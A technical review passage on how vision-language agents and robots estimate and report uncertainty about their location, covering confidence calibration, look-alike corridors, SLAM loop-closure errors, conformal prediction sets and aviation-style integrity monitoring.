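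The researchers first replaced the model's description of the image with a different one. The spread of confidence ratings hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons for the original model and in 82% to 90% for the calibrated one. They then hid parts of the model's reasoning. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75% of it, but rose again when they hid it all.

Confidence did not consistently drop in either the original model or the calibrated one after signs of doubt in the reasoning, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed by no more than 0.02 after 78.5% of these signs in the original model and 49.0% in the calibrated one.

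One of their measures compares the model's average confidence C with and without access to its own reasoning τ:

$$\text{TGS-self}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C\mid\tau)-\mu(C\mid\tau_{\text{hidden}})\bigr]$$

Here μ is the expected confidence for one question, and the outer average is over all questions. A score near zero means hiding the reasoning makes little difference on average. Across ten benchmarks, calibration training cut the expected calibration error from 0.432 to 0.116, but TGS-self went from 0.043 to −0.012, meaning the calibrated model was slightly more confident when it could not see its own reasoning.

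The model's confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one rose from 54% to 76%. The model still had the image and the question as input, so its confidence may have reflected how difficult each problem looked.

If a robot's confidence depended only on how ambiguous its current view looked, a robot that had passed a sign for corridor A and now saw only a beige wall would be no more confident than if it had never seen the sign. Yang and colleagues did not observe this failure, but it might occur, since they did not test memory of earlier images. Their models are also much smaller than those in the navigation tests, and most of their questions are about mathematics.

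*Loc3R-VLM* (2026) gets its confidence from a separate output trained to estimate the agent's position and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty is higher when the position is wrong, so it is a useful warning. But like other single-number scores, it cannot identify two candidate corridors, which the particle filter in Agrawal and Hayes's system could do.

### Confidence about where a photo shows

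Photo geolocation, in which a model works out where someone took a picture, offers more direct evidence about stated positions. *TimeSpot* (2026) measured the calibration of four models and found that all were overconfident. Their calibration errors were larger for countries than for continents.

| Model | Calibration error, continent | Calibration error, country |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.021 | 0.054 |
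| GPT-4o mini | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.076 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.098 | 0.142 |

These are older models, and naming a country is much easier than identifying a corridor. Still, the results show that good calibration at one level of detail does not guarantee it at the next, so a robot may be well calibrated about which building it is in but badly calibrated about which floor.

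In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested finer distinctions with five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They showed each model a street photo and asked whether the photographer had been within 150 metres of a named place. The model answered yes or no and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. When the correct answer was no, the named place was between 150 metres and 6 km away.

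A model that says yes to everything accepts every true claim but also every false one. Zhang and Wang therefore use a measure that separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a general tendency to say yes:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

H is the share of true claims the model accepts, F is the share of false claims it accepts, and z converts each share to a position on a standard bell curve. A model that accepts both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0, and one that accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones has a d′ of about 1. No model reached a d′ of 1 at the precision needed to confirm a delivery or a taxi drop-off.

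When the models accepted a false claim, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases. Ignoring answers below 0.8 would therefore remove only about a sixth of the false acceptances. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many correct acceptances it would also remove.

This evidence comes closest to a test of look-alike places, but the model receives only the name of the claimed place, so it must already know what that place looks like. An error may therefore come from poor knowledge of the city, even if the two places look nothing alike.

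In a second task, Zhang and Wang told the models that the user had taken the photo near a particular landmark, then asked for the exact location. The landmark was 0.5 to 6 km away. At sites where the models could work out little from the image alone, the typical error equalled the distance to the landmark, so the models had in effect repeated the hint. When the image is uninformative, the hint is the best evidence available, but models can still report that it gives only the general area.

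When the answer format allowed models to leave the building unknown, 43.6% of responses named no building, compared with 1.6% when the format required an answer. A robot interface that requires a room number could hide uncertainty in the same way.

### Descriptions that fit several places

An agent's description of its surroundings can be accurate without identifying its location. In *AcrossPlace*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well networks match a written description of a street photo to another photo of the same place. One network's first choice was right for 14.67% of descriptions when it had 500 places to choose from, but for 2.87% of the same descriptions when it had 8,425, because more of the other places fitted them.

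Some descriptions were also inaccurate. A reviewer checked 240 of them, all written by a small vision-language model, and found that the original photo fully supported only 166. A better model would write more accurate descriptions, and a better network would match more of them, but "I am in a beige corridor beside a fire door" would still be true on every floor with such a corridor, so a user also needs to know about the other floors.

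Developers ask for this kind of openness in general terms. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about their confidence. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. The spec ranked giving no answer above a hedged wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. By either standard, a robot that can't tell whether it is in corridor A or B should say so to someone who is coming to collect it. These documents state the developers' aims and are not evidence of how the models behave.

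### A test with matched places

No published study appears to have put a vision-language agent in matched places that look alike and tested whether it says that it could be in either one. Such a test would need trials that end with exactly the same image but differ in what the agent could know about its position.

A simulated building could have two corridors, A and B, that are identical inside but have different signs at their entrances. Every model would receive the same recorded journeys, so differences in how they explore would not affect the result. Except in the last two conditions below, the agent would be given a floor plan showing both corridors and told that the two were equally likely at the start.

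| Condition | What the agent has seen or been told | Correct confidence in A |
|---|---|---:|
| No clue | The journey starts inside the corridor | 50% |
| Remembered sign | It passed the sign for A on the way in | Almost 100% |
| Known odds | Nine journeys in ten start in A, the rest in B | 90% |
| Unmapped floor | The plan shows only A, but one journey in five starts in an identical corridor on an unmapped floor | 80% |

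An agent that always hedges might answer 50% in every condition. An agent that uses only the final image would give the same answer with the remembered sign as with no clue. Researchers would miss both faults if they tested only the first condition, where 50% is correct. They would also need to swap the corridors' names in half the trials, in case a model is biased toward the letter A.

At the end of some trials, the researchers would ask the agent only for a status report. In others, they would ask how probable each place was and what further evidence would distinguish them. If the agent named both corridors only when asked directly, it would have recognised the ambiguity without disclosing it. If it named only one even then, it probably had not recognised the ambiguity. Some trials should also require a single room number, to measure how much uncertainty is lost when the agent can give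 only one answer.

The main result would be how much more often the agent mentions both corridors with no clue to its position than with the remembered sign. With 100 independent trials in each condition and rates near 50%, the standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points. A gap of 20 points would be good evidence that the agent's reports depend on the information it has, but a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

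An overall score should not reward an agent for never committing to an answer, and TOPO-Bench's scoring rule could help prevent this. *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation* describes the benchmark's overall score as the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three accuracies: on the ambiguous returns and new places described earlier, and on returns to places without look-alikes. An agent that always declined to answer would be right about every new place, but its overall score would be zero because it would score zero on both kinds of return.

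Repeating the experiment in a real building would be harder, because corridors that look identical to a person may differ by a scratch or a reflection. Researchers would first have to check the final images with the strongest available image matcher. Otherwise, they might mark an agent as overconfident when it had found a real difference.

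## What an agent can do when it cannot tell two places apart

An agent that has narrowed its position to two look-alike places still has to report where it is and decide what to do next. It can act on the more likely place, reject the uncertain match, look for something that would tell the two apart, or ask a person. The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be, and the agent can only make that choice if its report includes both places.

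### Reporting two possible places

Many positioning services report a single point with an accuracy radius. Google's ARCore Geospatial API locates a phone by matching its surroundings to a visual model, and Google says it can often do so to within a metre. The API gives apps the phone's location through *GeospatialPose*, which defines horizontal accuracy as the radius, in metres, of a circle around the estimated point with a 68% chance of containing the true location. Khronos uses the same definition in its specification for OpenXR, a standard for virtual and augmented reality.

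Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to being in corridor A and a 40% probability to being in corridor B, 40 m away. If it knew which corridor it was in, it would know its position to about half a metre. A small circle around its estimated position in A can contain at most 60% of the probability, so a circle containing 68% has to reach B.

| What the agent believes | Radius of the 68% circle around A |
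|---|---:|
| 60% A, 40% B | about 40 m |
| 70% A, 30% B | 1.3 m |
| Equally likely to be anywhere within 48.5 m of A | 40 m |

The first and last rows have the same radius, but an agent in the first row needs to check only two places. In the middle row, the radius shrinks to 1.3 m because A alone holds more than 68% of the probability. The reported position looks precise, but there is still a 30% chance the agent is 40 m away. Centring the circle halfway between the corridors would cut the 40 m radius to 20 m, but the reported point would then be somewhere the agent cannot be.

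Google's class also reports altitude, orientation and an accuracy figure for each, but it has no field for a second candidate location. Its definition describes what the radius is meant to represent but does not specify how often the true location falls inside it.

An agent that cannot tell corridor A from corridor B can report a probability for each, such as "A 60%, B 40%". A route planner can use this list to check whether the next turn is the same from both. The list should also have an entry for "somewhere else", since the agent may be in a corridor that is not on the map. A sentence that names both corridors and what to check next is more useful to a person but harder for another program to use. A robot that works with people and software therefore needs to provide both the list and the sentence.

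### How one false match can ruin a map

A wrong position report may do little harm if the robot soon corrects it, but a wrong match is harder to undo while the robot is still building its map. In SLAM, a loop closure is a match between the current view and an earlier one, indicating that the robot has returned to a known place. The system stores the route as a graph of poses linked by odometry and loop closures, then adjusts all the poses to minimise their squared disagreement with these measurements.

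Suppose a robot drives 40 m along a straight corridor and records a pose every metre. The far end looks like the start, so the system adds a false loop closure that puts the first and last poses in the same spot. If every measurement has equal weight and d is the length of each step on the adjusted map, the system minimises

$$40(d-1)^2+(40d)^2$$

The minimum is at d = 1/41, so a single false match shrinks the 40 m corridor to just under 1 m. On a two-dimensional map, the corridor could instead curl into a ring.

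Robust methods limit the influence of measurements that fit badly. One way is to cap the cost of each loop closure at c², where c is the largest acceptable error. With c set to 1 m, leaving the corridor straight and rejecting the false closure costs 1, while shrinking the corridor costs 39. Lajoie and colleagues write the capped cost of an error r as

$$f_c(r)=\min_{\theta\in\{-1,+1\}}\left[\frac{1+\theta}{2}\,r^2+\frac{1-\theta}{2}\,c^2\right]$$

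where θ is +1 if the system accepts the closure and −1 if it rejects it. Earlier methods used related ideas. Vertigo gives each closure an adjustable switch, DCS reduces the weight of closures that fit badly, and RRR looks for large sets of closures that agree with one another.

Aliasing makes this harder because it tends to produce groups of false closures that agree with one another. In the 40 m corridor, rejecting 40 matching false closures would add a penalty of 40, slightly more than the penalty for shrinking the corridor to fit them all, so the system would choose the wrong map despite the cap.

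Lajoie and colleagues add a term to the objective that favours accepting all neighbouring closures or rejecting them all. If some closures in a false group fit badly enough to be rejected, this helps the system reject the others too. But the term favours accepting the whole group as much as rejecting it, so it would not solve the problem in the corridor example.

In simulations by Lajoie and colleagues, where up to half of the closures were false, the version with this term rejected every false closure. The version without it accepted a few, and neither rejected any true ones. They also added 20 false closures to each of three real recordings. On one of them, CSAIL, their method reduced the position error by 97% compared with odometry alone. RRR did almost as well, but Vertigo was slightly worse than odometry. DCS worked with only one of the three settings they tried, and not the one its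 developers recommend. Lajoie and colleagues' program was slow, and they tested it only on fairly small two-dimensional maps.

All these methods detect a false closure because it conflicts with odometry or with other closures. If the odometry has drifted by about the distance between two look-alike places, the false closure will fit, and these methods will not detect it.

### Refusing a match

*Reference-Induced Consensus for Selective Posed-Reference Visual Localization* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that returning no position delays the robot's next action, while accepting a wrong one can corrupt its tracking, map and actions. A system can reject matches using any of the confidence scores described earlier, but its designers have to decide how strict it should be.

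In *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates*, Claxton, Malone and colleagues (2024) measured how verifying position estimates affected a wheeled robot's navigation in an office and on a campus. A small network used 192 statistics about each match to predict whether the estimated position was within 0.5 m of the true one indoors, or within 1 m outdoors. The robot drove along a known route towards a goal 5 to 50 m away and stopped when a match accepted by the network placed it at the goal. A mission succeeded if the robot stopped within 0.5 m of the goal.

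Across three place recognition methods, refusing doubtful matches raised the average success rate from about 41% to 55% and cut the mean distance from the goal from 9.8 m to 3.1 m. The table shows the results for SALAD, the most accurate of the three.

| Rule for accepting a match | Missions completed | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept every match | 59.0% | 3.58 m | 50.0 m |
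| Loose distance threshold | 69.6% | 2.00 m | 50.0 m |
| Strict distance threshold | 31.6% | 13.17 m | 83.7 m |
| Trained network | 67.4% | 1.14 m | 50.0 m |

The robot did worse with the strict threshold than when it accepted every match. When it refused a correct match at the goal, it kept driving until it accepted another one. Refusing a match is therefore safe only if the robot does something safe in the meantime, such as slowing down or stopping. The robot completed slightly more missions with the loose threshold than with the trained network, but its mean error was smaller with the network, and neither method removed the 50 m errors.

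In a second experiment, the robot took the best accepted match from the last 1.5 m of travel and used odometry to work out its current position. With NetVLAD, the share of estimates within the limits rose from 94.1% to 98.3%, but the largest error was still 99 m. These failures had many causes, including changes in lighting and new obstacles, and Claxton and colleagues do not report how many involved look-alike places.

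Repetitive corridors are a harder test. Kang and colleagues used photos from Gangnam Station in Seoul, in two sets called B1 and B2. For each photo, their system retrieves eight mapped photos, calculates a camera pose from each, and combines the eight poses into one. It also estimates how reliable the combined pose is from how much the eight poses disagree and how well visual features match across the photos.

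When the system rejected the least reliable 30% of its estimates, the share with errors above 5 m or 20 degrees fell from 14.5% to 0.5% in B1 and from 25.6% to 10.6% in B2. But it could calculate a reliability score for only 74.7% of the photos in B1 and 47.3% in B2, so after the rejections it gave a position for about half of all photos in B1 and a third in B2. The gap between the two best retrieval scores predicted errors little better than chance.

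Like the spatial spread of retrieved photos, disagreement between the poses reveals a look-alike only if the shortlist includes photos from both places.

### Moving to a view that would decide

In active localisation, an agent chooses its movements partly for what they will reveal about its position, rather than waiting for a better view. For each possible movement, it predicts what it would see if it started from each candidate place. It then calculates how uncertain it would be after each possible observation and averages the results.

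Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in corridor A or corridor B, so it has one bit of uncertainty. Driving 5 m to a door sign that it misreads one time in ten would leave it 90% sure of one corridor, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A floor number in the lift lobby, 20 m away, might remove all the uncertainty. The agent has to weigh the extra certainty against the longer drive.

The movement also has to be safe whichever candidate place the agent is in. If corridor B has a staircase 3 m ahead, driving 5 m forward to look for a sign is unsafe when the agent might be in corridor B. The next view may be ambiguous too, so the planner in *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* considers which places each future observation might match.

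With two candidate positions, the agent can look for the nearest point where their surroundings differ. With many, each stop may rule out only some of them, and the best next stop depends on what the agent finds at the current one. Dudek, Romanik and Whitesides proved in *Localizing a Robot with Minimum Travel* (1998) that finding the shortest search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. They assumed an exact map, a compass and a perfect range sensor.

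They also gave an efficient strategy that limits how far the robot travels. If k places match the robot's first view, it travels at most (k − 1)d, where d is the length of the shortest tour that would confirm its true starting place. With four candidates and a 30 m tour, the limit is 90 m. A practical robot therefore doesn't need the shortest search, but no search will help if the corridors are identical everywhere it can go.

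### Asking a person

The robot can ask a person, who may know something it cannot find out, such as which floor they are on. It should ask for evidence that distinguishes between its possible locations. "What number is on the nearest door?" is better than "Am I in corridor A?", which invites the person to agree with the robot's guess.

A robot that asks a person which corridor it is in should treat the answer as evidence, since the person may be mistaken. Suppose people name the correct corridor 95% of the time. If the robot thought corridors A and B were equally likely, an answer of "B" raises its belief in B to 95%. If it was already 90% sure that it was in A, the same answer raises its belief in B from 10% to only 68%, and it might be worth checking the door number too.

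### When looking further pays

Suppose the agent's belief in the likeliest place is p, acting on the wrong place costs L, and looking further costs c. If looking would settle the matter, it pays when

$$(1-p)L>c$$

For example, suppose a delivery robot loses 300 seconds if it goes to the wrong corridor, and checking a sign takes 20 seconds. With a belief of 60% in A, it would lose an expected 0.4 × 300 = 120 seconds by acting immediately, so it should check the sign. It should stop checking once its belief is above 93.3%, because the expected loss from acting is then less than the 20 seconds needed to check. The same rule applies to asking a person, with c including the time the person spends answering.

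How serious a mistake is depends on the task. Confusing the two corridors does no immediate harm if the robot should drive straight ahead in both. But if one leads to a loading dock with a sharp drop, even a small chance of error may justify a long check.

A check is less useful if it can give the wrong answer. If the robot misreads the sign one time in ten, checking it at a belief of 60% reduces the chance of error from 40% to 10%. This saves 90 seconds on average, well over the 20 seconds the check takes. But at a belief of 92%, checking can't change the robot's decision, because even a reading of "B" would lower its belief in A only to 56%, and it would still go to A. Under the rule above, the robot would check anyway, because the rule treats every reading as correct.

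The rule also depends on p matching how often the agent is right. An agent that is 99% sure but right only 60% of the time will skip checks it needs.

### Candidate lists with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It does not require the scores to be accurate probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure, which works as follows for an agent that assigns a probability to each place:

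1. Collect n images with known locations that the network did not see in training.
2. For each image, calculate an error score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true place.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, list every place whose error score would be no higher than the threshold.

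With 99 images and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, the agent lists every place with a probability of at least 35%. It lists both A and B if it assigns them 60% and 40%, but only A if it assigns them 97% and 3%.

The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha\le P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\le 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where Y is the true place and C(X) is the list for image X. The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains the guarantee in terms of ranks. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

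The choice of score affects how useful the list is. With three identical corridors at 33% each, the threshold above would leave the list empty. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an alternative that adds places from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold, so it would usually list at least two of the three. A set defined by distance from one estimated pose, like an accuracy radius, has to cover everything between two candidates to include both.

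Researchers have proposed conformal prediction for several localisation tasks. *Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees* (2025) applies it to identifying a building or floor, and *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) to matching rooms with descriptions. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) uses it to bound errors in SLAM. When conformal prediction gives an agent several possible places, the agent can look further or ask a person.

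### Two recent navigation systems

*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to help a robot search for an object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar home. A vision-language model scores each direction the robot could take, and the robot ignores directions that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers found a successful path in each of 500 simulated searches and recorded the lowest score along it. The threshold gives at least a 70% chance of keeping every step of a successful path, if one exists.

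In HM3D, one set of simulated homes, the success rate rose from 81.0% to 86.0%. On a real robot it rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, but each version had just 24 trials, so the difference is only four successes. The researchers calibrated the real robot in simulation as well, so its guarantee holds only if the simulated searches are representative of real ones.

The software gives the robot its pose at every step, so the guarantee covers the robot's choice of direction but not its position. If the pose put the robot in the wrong corridor, the threshold would not reveal the error.

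*Prune-Then-Plan* (Frahm, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also calibrates a vision-language model's choices, but without conformal prediction. Its agent explores a building to answer questions about it. People labelled about 5,500 possible directions as good or bad, and the program uses the scores of the bad ones to decide which new directions to discard. The agent then goes to the nearest remaining one.

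On the OpenEQA benchmark, Frahm and colleagues' system raised the answer score from 29.2 to 34.3 and a measure of path efficiency from 24.7 to 29.1, compared with 3D-Mem, the system it builds on. On a second benchmark, path efficiency hardly changed, from 25.6 to 25.7. The pruning rule comes from a statistical test that normally limits the rate of false findings, but Frahm and colleagues treat the test's error level as a setting to tune, so the rule does not guarantee how often the agent keeps a good direction.

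### Coverage on average and in each corridor

The main limitation of prediction sets is that they can reach the promised coverage overall while always failing for one group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always contain the right answer for a group of people that makes up 90% of cases and never for the group that makes up the other 10%, so overall coverage is 90%, as promised. The agent that always answered "A, 90%" has the same problem if it lists only A, because its set is wrong whenever it is somewhere else.

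Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that exact coverage for every individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), a method that guaranteed such coverage for continuously varying inputs would have to return a trivial set. For an agent in a building, that set could include every room.

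Coverage for each place is a more modest goal that can be achieved. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that sets a separate threshold for each possible answer. In the example, the network always gives B a probability of 10%, so the error score for images from B is always 0.9. The threshold for B is therefore 0.9, and the agent always lists B alongside A. For 90% coverage, this method needs at least nine calibration images from each place, preferably from separate visits. It cannot help with a corridor nobody has recorded.

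Failures can also cluster in difficult views. Pathak and Seifi (2026), in *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, predicted the future pose of a head-mounted camera. Their prediction sets contained the true pose about 90% of the time overall, but only about 60% in the hardest quarter of the images. But they defined the hardest images as those with the largest errors, which largely explains the lower figure. If the sets miss 10% of all images and every miss falls in that quarter, coverage there must be 60%. We could learn more about look-alike places from the result if they had grouped the images by something known in advance, such as which corridor they showed.

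### Integrity: a limit on undetected errors

Aviation uses a stricter standard called integrity, which limits the chance that a navigation system gives a dangerously wrong position without raising an alarm. The system calculates a protection level, a distance that the true error should almost never exceed. If this distance is greater than the largest safe error for the task, the system warns the pilot. For a precision approach, international aviation standards allow a risk of about two in ten million per landing that a dangerous error goes unreported.

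The same approach would suit the agent with a 60% belief in A and a 40% belief in B. Its protection level would be at least 40 m, so it would raise an alarm if it needed to know its position within 1 m. It would also raise an alarm if its beliefs were 70% and 30%. The 68% circle would shrink to 1.3 m, but a 30% chance of being at B is still far too high. But an agent that had wrongly ruled out B would calculate a small protection level and raise no alarm.

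Visual navigation is far from meeting this standard. Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, write that the lack of integrity protection has limited its use where safety is critical. Claxton and colleagues call their network an integrity monitor, but they use "integrity" more loosely, to mean how far a system can be trusted to keep its errors within a set tolerance. In their second experiment, 1.7% of the accepted NetVLAD estimates were outside the tolerance. This is far higher than the risk per landing, although the two are not directly comparable because the 1.7% is a rate per estimate.

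Testing alone could hardly show that the risk of an undetected failure is below two in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15 million independent trials without such a failure. A conformal set with the same error rate would need about five million calibration cases before it could exclude any place.

Satellite receivers can detect a faulty signal by comparing it with the others. The same check works less well for look-alike places, where dozens of visual features can all match the same wrong position. Checking the camera against a different kind of sensor would help more. A barometer, for example, could distinguish two identical corridors on different floors by their air pressure, though not two on the same floor.
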